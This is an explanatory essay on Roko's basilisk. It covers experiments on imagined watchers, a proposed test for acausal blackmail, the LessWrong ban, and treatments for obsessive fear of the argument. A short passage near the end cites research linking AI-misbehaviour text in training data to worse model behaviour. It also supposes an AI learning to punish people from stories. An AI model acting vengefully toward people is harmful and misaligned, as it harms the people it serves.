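TOM can't find out whether EGBERT exists, but an engineer watching TOM could see whether it had started trying to please EGBERT. "Influence" can mean that the idea of an agent changes what someone does, or that the agent itself changes it. A child who tidies her room in December because she thinks Father Christmas is watching is influenced by what her parents told her, not by Father Christmas, and she would tidy it just as carefully if he were real.

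Psychologists can test whether an idea changes behaviour by presenting it to some people and not to others. They have done this with an invisible princess, a ghost, words about God and pictures of eyes.

### An invisible princess and a ghost

In *Princess Alice is watching you*, Piazza, Bering and Ingram (2011) gave children aged five to six and eight to nine a difficult task with rules they might be tempted to break. They told one group that an invisible person called Princess Alice was watching from an empty chair, had a real adult watch a second group, and left a third unsupervised. A hidden camera recorded whether the children cheated and how soon.

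Children who said they believed in Alice held out longer before cheating. When the researchers excluded the sceptics from the analysis, Alice deterred cheating about as well as the adult did. The sceptics who cheated did so only after checking that nobody was there.

The researchers could choose which children heard about Alice, but not which ones believed in her. Children who believe what an adult tells them may also be more likely to follow an adult's rules. Leaving out the sceptics therefore makes the comparison with the other groups less reliable, even though the researchers allowed for differences in temperament.

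An earlier experiment used a ghost as the imagined agent. Bering, McLeod and Shackelford (2005), in *Reasoning about Dead Agents Reveals Possible Adaptive Trends*, gave 127 students a hard test of spatial reasoning and offered $50 for the highest score. They warned the students that a fault in the program sometimes showed the answer before the question, and asked them to clear the answer at once by pressing the space bar. In fact, the researchers had planted five of these "faults" to measure how long each student looked at the answer.

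One group simply took the test. A second group read that the test was dedicated to Paul Kellogg, a graduate student who had recently died. A third group read the same dedication, and the experimenter also mentioned seeing Paul's ghost in the testing room. Two women in this group agreed to continue only if the experimenter left the door ajar.

| Group | Average time before clearing the answer | Score on questions with a leaked answer | Score on the whole test |
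|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 7.2 seconds | 74% | 56% |
| Dedication only | 6.3 seconds | 66% | 53% |
| Dedication and ghost | 4.3 seconds | 65% | 45% |

The students who heard about the ghost cleared the answers about three seconds sooner than those who heard no story. But comparing the ghost group with the dedication group isolates the effect of the ghost, and that difference was not statistically significant. The first two columns of figures leave out the first leaked answer, which the researchers decided to treat as practice after several students asked for help with it. With all five answers included, the groups' times did not differ significantly.

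The ghost group also did worse on the test overall, so the story may have distracted them. Bering and colleagues replied that distracted students should have been slower to clear the answers. But nervous students might press a key quickly whether or not they were trying to be honest.

### Words about God

Shariff and Norenzayan (2007), in *God Is Watching You*, tried a subtler method. Half of their 50 participants unscrambled sentences, some of which contained the words "spirit", "divine", "God", "sacred" and "prophet". The other half skipped this task. Each participant then received ten one-dollar coins and chose how many to keep and how many to leave for an anonymous stranger. Economists call this the dictator game, because the stranger has no say.

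Those who had read the religious words left $4.22 on average, and the others left $1.84. The difference was 1.07 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had read the religious words would leave more than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 78% of the time.

In a second study of 75 people from the wider Vancouver community, the control group unscrambled neutral sentences. The religious group left $4.56 and the control group $2.56. A third group, whose sentences contained "civic", "jury", "court", "police" and "contract", left $4.44.

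Words about juries and contracts worked almost as well as the religious ones, so people may not have needed to imagine a divine watcher, although "police" may have suggested a human one. Shariff and Norenzayan thought the religious words might have made people feel watched, or might simply have brought generosity to mind. Hardly any participants noticed a connection between the sentences and the money, so their situation was very different from that of someone who lies awake thinking about a superintelligence.

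Two attempts by other researchers to repeat the experiment failed, according to FORRT's *God Is Watching You*, an entry in an online record of replications. In one of them, Gomes and McCullough published their plan before collecting data, which stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most exciting answer. The other used Japanese students, for whom the words may have had different associations. In *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (2018), Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough considered the wider question of religion and generosity unsettled, because recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, disagreed with replications planned in advance.

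### Pictures of eyes

The largest body of evidence concerns pictures of eyes. In a well-known field experiment, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put a picture above the honesty box where their colleagues paid for coffee. The picture showed eyes in some weeks and flowers in others. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

Several teams have since combined the results of many such experiments. Nettle and colleagues (2013) looked at generosity, as did Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) covers bad behaviour, and *How do eye cues affect behaviors* (Wang, Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of behaviour.

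| Meta-analysis | Evidence combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nettle and colleagues | 7 dictator-game studies with 887 people | No reliable change in the average gift, but 39% higher odds of giving something |
| Northover and colleagues | 26 experiments on the average gift and 27 on whether people gave anything | No evidence of an effect on either |
| Dear and colleagues | 15 experiments with 2,035 people | 35% less antisocial behaviour |
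| Wang and colleagues | 216 results from 91 articles | A small effect, 0.117 standard deviations |

If half of people normally give something, raising the odds by 39% would bring the figure to 58%. Northover's team had far more data on this question, with nearly 20,000 people in their second analysis (Fradera, 2016, *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that "Big Brother" eyes boost generosity*). The effect Wang and colleagues found is about a ninth the size of Shariff and Norenzayan's first result. If behavior follows a bell curve, an effect that size means a person who had seen eyes would behave better than one who hadn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if eyes had no effect.

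Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, objected that the analysis by Northover's team left out field experiments such as the coffee experiment. He said the effect might be weak and short-lived in economic games but stronger in ordinary life, and that only replications in the right conditions could settle this. He may be right, but until somebody runs them, the strongest results for the effect come from the experiments that other teams have replicated least closely.

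In *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021), Rotella, Sparks and colleagues also asked whether people felt watched. They gave students $10 to divide with another participant, either in private, in private with a picture of eyes on the computer screen, or knowing that the others in the session would see the decision. Neither the eyes nor knowing that others would see the decision increased how much the 355 students gave.

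On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated how watched they felt at 2.7 when they decided in private, 2.4 when they saw pictures of eyes and 3.6 when their decision was public. The pictures did not make them feel watched. Making the decision public did, but it did not make them more generous. The experiment is poor evidence for the effect, but it is also a weak test of it, because a game in which real observers make no difference is unlikely to reveal the influence of imaginary ones.

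### Watchers that people only imagine

People who fear the basilisk imagine an agent without seeing a picture of one. The closest experiment to their situation is reported in *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to spend a minute imagining a pair of eyes watching them, imagining a flower in bloom, or emptying their minds. The participants then played two games, and the researchers analysed the choices of 82 of them.

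In the first game, participants divided 100 tokens with another person. Those who had imagined eyes gave 43 on average, those who had imagined a flower gave 42, and those who had emptied their minds gave 48. The differences were not statistically significant. In the second game, participants received a small sum and considered 24 proposals to give up part of it for a charitable cause. Those who had imagined eyes accepted 14 on average, compared with 10 for those who had imagined a flower and 9 for those who had emptied their minds.

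Imagining eyes made people report a stronger feeling of being watched, but this feeling did not explain why they gave more to charity. Lv and colleagues suggest that the exercise reminded people of their own standards. Alternatively, participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, since they had just been told to imagine being watched and were then asked whether they felt watched.

### Tempting fate

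Someone may reject the argument for the basilisk and still feel that defying it is asking for trouble. Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich studied a similar feeling in *Why People Are Reluctant to Tempt Fate* (2008). In one scenario, a student waiting to hear whether Stanford will admit him gets a Stanford T-shirt from his mother. Readers thought he was less likely to get in if he wore the shirt than if he put it away, though hardly anyone would say that what an applicant wears at home can affect an admissions decision.

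Risen and Gilovich argue that wearing the shirt brings to mind how embarrassing a rejection would be, and that people tend to judge an outcome as more likely when it comes to mind easily. If they are right, a person can have the feeling without believing in a punisher. Defying the basilisk could make torture easier to picture, and so make it seem more likely, even to someone who is sure that nobody is keeping a record.

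The replications are mixed here too. Many Labs 2 (2018), a project in which laboratories around the world repeated earlier studies, found the effect, but it was smaller. A later replication at several universities, which Risen and Gilovich helped plan, did not find it. All of these studies measured what people thought would happen to someone in a story, which is easier to shift than what they would do with their own money.

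### What an experiment on acausal blackmail would have to compare

In all the experiments with imagined watchers, participants heard an experimenter's remark, read a word on a page or saw a picture on a screen before they acted. These are ordinary causes that came from living people. Bering and colleagues made up Paul Kellogg, so any effect his ghost had on the students came from the story.

If the testing room really had contained a ghost who had never shown himself to anybody, the students who heard the story would have behaved the same whether or not he had a policy of punishing cheats, so he would have gained nothing by punishing anyone. The students were in the same position as Bob when he had only heard a rumour about Alice.

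Whoever tells the story is the one who gains. A fundraiser could collect money by frightening donors with a future AI, even if nobody ever built one. The basilisk story would then have a real effect on people, but the fundraiser would be exerting the influence, and donors could investigate him like any other fundraiser.

To test for acausal blackmail, a researcher would have to vary the agent's policy while keeping what people hear about it the same. She could write two programs, one that will fine people next month for refusing a request and one that won't, and toss a coin to assign each participant to one of them. If she tells everyone the same thing, both groups should comply about equally often, apart from chance. Letting participants read their program would produce a difference, but only because reading it causally affects what they know.

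A defender of the basilisk could object that the argument relies on the agent and its target reasoning alike, and that a coin toss removes this link. The researcher might instead let a program choose its own policy by reasoning about how people will respond, then ask people who know nothing else about it to predict its choice. Accurate predictions would be interesting, but she would have to rule out that people were relying on what they already knew about similar programs. Predicting a program that somebody has already written is also much easier than predicting a superintelligence that nobody has designed.

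### Fears that help to bring about what they predict

An imagined agent might also become real because people act on the idea of it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes this kind of process with the example of a sound bank that fails because customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw more money than it can pay out at once. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of theorists formed at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, later coined the word "hyperstition" for fictions that make themselves real. Some writers now use it for stories about AI.

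The rumour frightens the bank's customers, and their withdrawals then cause the failure, so the failure does not cause their fear. If fear of the basilisk led enough people to build a superintelligence, the fear would likewise come before the superintelligence.

Suppose a vengeful AI will exist only if at least 1,000 frightened people help to build it. If Bob expects only a few others to help, he has nothing to fear and no reason to join them. If he expects 5,000 to help, he will think the AI is going to exist whatever he does, and he may want to help so that it doesn't punish him. Either expectation will prove correct if everyone shares it. Everyone would be better off if nobody helped, and people who can talk to each other and pass laws can reach that outcome by ordinary means.

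Bob is also in a worse position than a customer of the bank, who gets his cash if he reaches the counter in time. If Bob helps, he gets nothing until the AI exists, and then he has to hope that it is the AI he feared and that it recognises his help.

People who fear the basilisk predict that a superintelligence will exist and that it will punish those who didn't help. By acting on their fear, they could make the first prediction come true without the second. The AI would punish people only if its builders designed it to or if it acquired that policy in some other way.

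Imagined agents might influence real AI systems through the text on which developers train them. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models on varying amounts of writing about AI misbehaviour, and found that more of it led to worse behaviour in tests. They did not study threats against people who had failed to help build AI, but a system could conceivably learn to be vengeful from stories about vengeful machines, including the many retellings of Roko's argument.

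Such a system would be dangerous, and Bob would have the same reason to worry about it as about any other badly trained machine. But it would have learned its habit from stories, whether or not the policy had ever brought it any help. Developers could deal with the problem by changing the training text or the training process, without settling any question in decision theory.

### Whether anyone has built AI out of this fear

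There appears to be no documented case of anyone building AI, or paying others to build it, because they feared it would punish them for refusing. Roko reported nightmares but no donations. The April 2026 post argued that a person who took the basilisk seriously would rationally speed up AI development, but it gave no example of anyone who had. People might be embarrassed to admit this motive, so a few cases could have gone unrecorded. Such people would be hard to distinguish from the many who work on AI for money, out of curiosity or because they expect it to do good.

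The nearest thing to an example may be Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to prepare for a superintelligent AI. The church said on its website that machines might need to see who was friendly to their cause, and that it planned to track who had helped and for how long. A basilisk would need a similar record. But Levandowski had already spent years working on self-driving cars, and the church described its aim as a peaceful transition and did not mention torture.

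A different fear, that a rival would develop AI first, has demonstrably led people to build it. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Altman was worried about a company that already existed and whose progress he could follow in the news.

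## How the fear sustains itself, and what helps

The idea that a future AI might punish anyone who failed to help build it has frightened people since 2010. Some of them stayed frightened for months, even after reading many explanations of why the threat is empty. Psychologists have studied other fears that persist in this way, usually about germs, accidents or sins.

### The post, the ban and the publicity

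When Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post, he quoted its sentence about the person who had terrible nightmares. He said he was removing the post to spare other people such nightmares and to keep anyone from giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky closed the discussion about four hours after Roko had started it, with a notice that the anthropologist Beth Singler quotes in *dont read this post* (2016). He claimed that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and banned any further mention of the topic. The ban lasted about five years. Yudkowsky had had little time to find out how readers were affected, and the only case Roko had described was the anonymous person with the nightmares.

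In a Reddit statement that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He compared the post to an image in David Langford's short story *BLIT* (1988) that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. The story gave this kind of "basilisk" its name. He thought reading the post could do nobody any good, so even a remote chance that some version of the idea was dangerous was enough reason to delete it.

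The post arguably had some value. Roko meant it as a warning about a proposed design for AI, and if he had been right, the designers would have needed to know, though he could have told them privately. Yudkowsky's reasoning also leaves out the harm of deleting something in public, which turned out to be serious.

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for information that can harm people by being known. Roko's post was a possible hazard in two ways: knowing the argument might lead a future AI to punish the reader, and it might make the reader miserable. The argument doesn't have to be sound to cause misery. Bostrom advised that in many cases "the best response is no response". LessWrong now draws a similar lesson from the ban, but warns that one unusual incident can't support strong conclusions.

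The ban drew attention to the idea. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it a few months later. The singer Grimes named a character in a 2015 music video Rococo Basilisk, and a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* refers to it. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, one participant guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had introduced the basilisk to perhaps a hundred more people, which was surely much too low.

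The ban probably made things worse for people who were already frightened. They couldn't ask about the argument on the forum where people understood it best, and anyone looking for signs of danger could take the ban as one. Yudkowsky's later remark that he was withholding further objections could also make the fear worse by leaving anxious readers to wonder what they are.

### How many people it has frightened

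Outside writers often described LessWrong's members as terrified of the basilisk. Rob Bensinger, who tried to correct the record in 2015, complained that the *Slate* article never established how many members, if any, believed in it. LessWrong likewise reports that journalists had no evidence of widespread belief apart from the ban. It quotes the writer Gwern, a longtime member, who thought only a few people there took the basilisk very seriously.

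In *Out of curiosity, what is the fraction of LW posters that believes*, another discussion on the forum, the person who started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk explains that it was a response to worried readers, because answering them one by one by email "doesn't scale". The discussion describes people who were obsessed with the basilisk although they knew it was a silly idea.

Another participant had a similar but milder reaction to the description of Hell in James Joyce's novel *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. This reader had always thought Hell extremely unlikely to exist, but the story made it feel more probable. People can therefore be frightened of something they don't believe in, so counting believers will miss some of those in distress.

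Raemon, the LessWrong moderator who wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* in 2023, reported that about once a month the moderators met a new user worried about the basilisk or a similar threat. This figure leaves out people who worry without posting, and it might count someone twice if they opened a second account.

Raemon's and Gwern's reports are compatible. Gwern was describing established members, most of whom had come to the forum for other reasons, whereas many of the new users may have come because they were already afraid. So many people have now heard of the basilisk that it can steadily produce a few frightened people even if it frightens only a small fraction of those who hear of it.

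*The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the blogger Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, all the unfriendly AIs would join forces to torture her "until the end of the universe". Her scenario is close to the reverse of Roko's, so nobody could escape both punishments. Her description of this fear doesn't explain anything that she or people around her did later.

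### An old kind of fear

Singler studies the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who don't regard them as religious. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, she considers what the basilisk owes to older religious arguments and how people came to expect the superintelligence to act as a being with its own intentions. She finds the religious parallels significant because LessWrong's members openly reject religion and try to perfect human reasoning. "It's interesting that this explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories," she told the science blog Last Word on Nothing.

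The threat resembles religious stories of a final judgment. In both, an all-powerful judge will come, will know who helped and who did not, and may recreate the dead to punish them. The people most at risk are those who have heard the message and ignored it.

Singler doesn't try to decide whether the argument is valid, and its resemblance to a sermon can't settle that question. The resemblance also doesn't show that LessWrong's members held the belief as a faith, since most of those who discussed it rejected it.

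Comparing the fear of acausal blackmail to the fear of damnation helps in understanding it. Clergy have long known believers who dread damnation so much that no reassurance satisfies them, a condition now called scrupulosity. John Bunyan described something like it in his autobiography, *Grace Abounding to the Chief of Sinners* (1666). An unwanted thought of selling Christ kept coming into his head. One day he felt that he had given in to it, and he became convinced that God would never forgive him. He searched the Bible for a verse that would prove him wrong. Each one he found comforted him only until he remembered the passage about Esau, who sold his birthright and could not get it back.

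Nobody can diagnose Bunyan from a book he wrote more than 350 years ago. But knowing the Bible very well did not end his fear, because he could always find another verse to worry about.

### How the loop works

Raemon thinks that many of the people who write to LessWrong are caught in an "anxiety loop". Suppose Bob reads about the basilisk one evening and it bothers him more than he expected. The loop might go like this:

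1. The thought of the AI comes into his head while he is brushing his teeth. He didn't choose to think about it.
2. He remembers that the AI will supposedly punish people who have thought about it, and concludes that having the thought has put him in more danger.
3. He looks for an argument that will settle the matter, and reads that a future AI would gain nothing by punishing him.
4. He feels relieved and goes to bed.
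5. The next day he wonders whether the argument covers an AI with a different decision theory, or whether he really understood it. The thought is back, with a new question attached.

The relief in step 4 reinforces Bob's searching, so he is likely to search again the next time he feels afraid. He also finds new variants of the threat as he reads, and he may count each one as further exposure.

A commenter on Raemon's post had thought about acausal blackmail for about ten months and recognised this pattern. They worried mainly that they had already thought about it in too much detail. Raemon had included Critch's essay on acausal normalcy to give anxious readers something calmer to think about, but the commenter found it made the subject "a bit more scary". They seem to have worried that the threat is easier to bring about if short arguments can replace detailed simulations.

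Bob's fear suits the loop better than most because, according to the story, thinking about the AI exposes him to punishment. He can't check whether he has thought about it too much without thinking about it again. A man who worries that he left the gas on can go and look, and worrying doesn't make a leak more likely. Bob's punishment would also come decades from now, so the lack of an attack so far doesn't reassure him. And he can always imagine another AI that the last refutation didn't cover.

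The belief in step 2 is mistaken, however convincing it feels, because Bob learns nothing about how a real AI would behave from worrying about an imagined one.

### What research on similar fears has found

Psychologists have studied the parts of this loop in people with other worries. None of the studies discussed here involved people afraid of the basilisk, so applying them to Bob requires some guesswork.

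Unwanted thoughts are normal. In *You Can Run but You Can't Hide*, Radomsky and colleagues (2014) interviewed 777 students in 13 countries, and about 94% reported at least one intrusive thought in the previous three months. According to the usual psychological account, such a thought becomes an obsession when a person decides it means something terrible.

One such interpretation is called thought-action fusion. Shafran, Thordarson and Rachman (1996), in *Thought-Action Fusion in Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, distinguished two forms. In the moral form, thinking about a bad act seems almost as wrong as doing it. In the second form, thinking about an event seems to make it more likely, so someone might feel that picturing a relative in a car crash raises the risk of a crash. The researchers developed a questionnaire and gave it to 147 people with obsessional problems, 190 students and 122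 other adults, and the people with obsessional problems tended to score higher. A questionnaire can't show whether these beliefs cause obsessions or result from them.

Rassin and colleagues (1999) tested whether believing a thought is dangerous makes it more intrusive in *Thought-Action Fusion as a Causal Factor in the Development of Intrusions*. They connected students to a machine that could supposedly detect whenever they thought of the word "apple". They told 19 of them that this thought might give another person an electric shock, which they could stop by quickly pressing a button. They told another 26 only that the machine could detect the word. The students who believed the thought was dangerous had it more often, felt worse about it and tried harder to avoid it.

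Of these experiments, this one is closest to Bob's situation, because the students believed that an ordinary thought could lead to someone getting hurt. The experiment was small and used a harmless word, but it suggests that warning people not to think about a future blackmailer could make some of them think about it more.

Research on reassurance matches the next steps of the loop. *Morbid Preoccupations, Health Anxiety and Reassurance* (Salkovskis and Warwick, 1986) describes two patients with severe fears about their health. Reassurance calmed them briefly, but then their anxiety returned, and with it the urge to ask again. Two patients is a very small sample, though therapists who treat obsessions often describe the same pattern.

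Checking can also make people less sure of what they have checked. In *Repeated Checking Causes Memory Distrust* (2003), van den Hout and Kindt had healthy volunteers repeatedly check a gas stove on a computer screen. The volunteers remembered the last check as accurately as people who had been checking something else, but they found their memories less vivid and trusted them less. Similarly, after reading a refutation for the twentieth time, Bob may understand it as well as he ever did and yet feel less certain that he does.

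People also differ in how much uncertainty they can bear. *Experimental Manipulation of Intolerance of Uncertainty* (Ladouceur, Gosselin and Dugas, 2000) describes an experiment that used a gambling game to make 21 people less tolerant of uncertainty and another 21 more tolerant. The first group worried more about the game. This could help explain why a good argument doesn't satisfy someone like Bob. He wants to be certain that no possible agent will ever harm him, and nobody can prove that, just as nobody can prove that he won't be hit by a bus.

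### Whether it helps to push the thought away

Trying to force a thought out of mind can backfire. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. They thought of the bear more than once a minute on average. When the researchers then told them to think of the bear, they did so more often than students who had been free to think of it from the start.

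In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) combined 28 controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound of this kind. The rebound isn't inevitable. In a second experiment, Wegner's team told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, and they were less preoccupied with the bear later.

In *Improving Mental Health by Training the Suppression of Unwanted Thoughts* (2023), Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson challenged the idea that suppressing thoughts is harmful. They trained 120 adults in 16 countries online for three days. Each participant listed neutral events, hopes, and fears about the future, and chose a cue word for each. During training, 61 participants looked at the cues for some of their fears and practised blocking whatever came to mind, without distracting themselves. The others did the same with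 neutral events.

The fears people practised suppressing became less vivid and less upsetting, and the benefit remained three months later. Among participants with likely post-traumatic stress disorder, a combined measure of poor mental health fell by about 16% in those who suppressed fears and 5% in those who suppressed neutral events. Six of the 61 said their suppressed fears had become more vivid, but events that had not been suppressed became more vivid about as often.

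Mamat and Anderson's participants faced a reminder and stopped the thought for a few seconds at a time, whereas Wegner's students had to watch for thoughts of a white bear for five minutes and report each one. Watching for a thought may help to keep it in mind. Bob's attempts to avoid the basilisk are probably more like Wegner's experiment, since he keeps checking whether he is thinking about it.

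The training may therefore be worth trying for some frightening thoughts, but it is too early to recommend it for this one. Mamat and Anderson did not specifically recruit people with obsessions, and someone who believes a thought is dangerous could turn blocking it into another ritual.

### Treatments that clinicians have tested

The best-established psychological treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is exposure and response prevention. The patient deliberately faces what triggers the fear and doesn't carry out the ritual that usually brings relief. Someone afraid of germs might touch a door handle and not wash his hands. The anxiety often fades without the ritual, and when it doesn't, he learns he can put up with it.

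Foa and colleagues (2005) compared this treatment with the drug clomipramine in a trial of 122 adults and counted how many were much or very much improved after 12 weeks.

| Treatment | Patients who improved |
|---|---|
| Exposure and response prevention | 62% |
| Clomipramine | 42% |
| Both | 70% |
| Placebo pill | 8% |

Doctors now usually try a newer group of antidepressants, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, before clomipramine, because they tend to have milder side effects.

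Bob's rituals are searching for refutations and going over arguments in his head, rather than something visible like washing his hands. *Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment of Obsessive Thoughts* (Freeston et al., 1997) reports a trial with 29 patients whose obsessions were also mostly mental. The treatment combined exposure and response prevention with an explanation of how obsessions work and exercises in questioning the importance of the thoughts. Treated patients improved more than people on a waiting list, and their improvement lasted for at least six months.

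In a larger trial, reported in *Treatment of Obsessions* (2010), Whittal and colleagues assigned 73 adults to cognitive behavioural therapy, stress management training, or a waiting list. Both treatments helped a good deal, and the therapy aimed at obsessions did only slightly better than stress management. People may not need to address the content of an obsession to recover from it.

Some people who fear the basilisk worry about many things, and may have something closer to generalised anxiety disorder than to OCD. Ladouceur, Dugas and colleagues (2000) treated 26 people with generalised anxiety disorder, mainly by helping them to tolerate uncertainty, and 20 no longer met the criteria afterwards.

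For Bob, treatment might mean reading a sentence such as "I can't be completely certain that no AI will ever punish me" and then not looking anything up. He would not have to tell himself that the AI is coming. The aim would be to leave the question unanswered and find that he can still cook dinner, go to work and sleep. This is an extrapolation from treatments for other obsessions, and it is best done with a therapist experienced in treating them.

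Friends can help without joining in the ritual. They can explain once why the threat fails, since Bob may not have known. Repeating the explanation every evening gives him only reassurance, so if he asks again, a friend might say that it sounds like the same worry and suggest doing something else.

### Raemon's guesses

Raemon's advice in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* comes from talking to worried users, and he calls it his "first guesses". He hadn't seen anyone who was really worried stop worrying, so he wasn't sure what worked.

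He suggests sleep, exercise and time with friends, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is hard. Someone whose friends brush the subject aside could ask one of them to take it seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. Setting a limit reassures the friend that the conversations will end, and may keep them from becoming another search for certainty.

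He also recommends seeing a therapist, or reading a self-help book on cognitive behavioural therapy if finding a therapist is too difficult. He would bet that more than 30% of people who have been anxious about this for over a month have symptoms of depression or anxiety that a psychiatrist could help with. A commenter added that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade, which fits the results of the stress-management trial.

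Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, and says they aren't worried about acausal blackmail and spend their time on ordinary things. The group may exclude people who were badly frightened and stopped discussing the subject. But it does show that a person can find these ideas interesting, or even important, without being afraid of them.

One piece of his advice could make matters worse. He argues that people should think about something else, because thinking about acausal blackmail is either dangerous or harmless, and if it's harmless, worrying is a waste of time. The conclusion is sensible, but suggesting that the thought may be dangerous repeats the belief that keeps the loop going. A therapist would normally try to weaken that belief, and would not ask the patient to act on it. Bob can stop searching because it isn't helping him, and he doesn't need to fear what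 will happen if the thought comes back.

Fear that disrupts someone's sleep, work or relationships for more than a few weeks is a good reason to see a doctor or therapist, whatever the fear is about. Anyone who is thinking of harming themselves should contact a crisis line or emergency services straight away.

### Whether this evades the argument

Some readers object that calling the fear a symptom avoids the question of whether it is justified. A commenter on Raemon's post thought its intended readers would be indignant at being told to move on without an answer to the argument. The commenter also pointed out that changing someone's feelings is "not an argument at all". Raemon wondered whether readers had disliked the post because it seemed to assume that worried people had an anxiety problem.

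The objection is right that a diagnosis can't refute an argument. If Bob had OCD and the basilisk argument were sound, he would still be in danger. The argument has to fail on its merits, and the main reason it does is that an imagined AI gains nothing by punishing people who can't tell whether it would. Assessing the argument is separate from treating Bob, so his therapist doesn't need an opinion about it.

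A fear can be about a real danger and still be compulsive. Germs do make people ill, so it is sensible to wash your hands before a meal, but not to wash them forty times a day. A doctor can treat that compulsion without denying that germs exist. In the same way, Bob can take an interest in whether advanced AIs might threaten each other and still recognise that looking up the basilisk at three in the morning is a compulsion rather than research.

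Raemon admits that the difference is hard to recognize in oneself. He compares it to wanting to text an ex at two in the morning. Texting them might sometimes be a good idea, but probably not until the urge has weakened. Another sign is whether the answer could change anything. Someone investigating a question can usually say what would settle it and what they would do differently afterwards. If Bob has already decided not to help build the AI, and he responds to each answer only by looking for another exception, he can stop without settling every question in decision theory.
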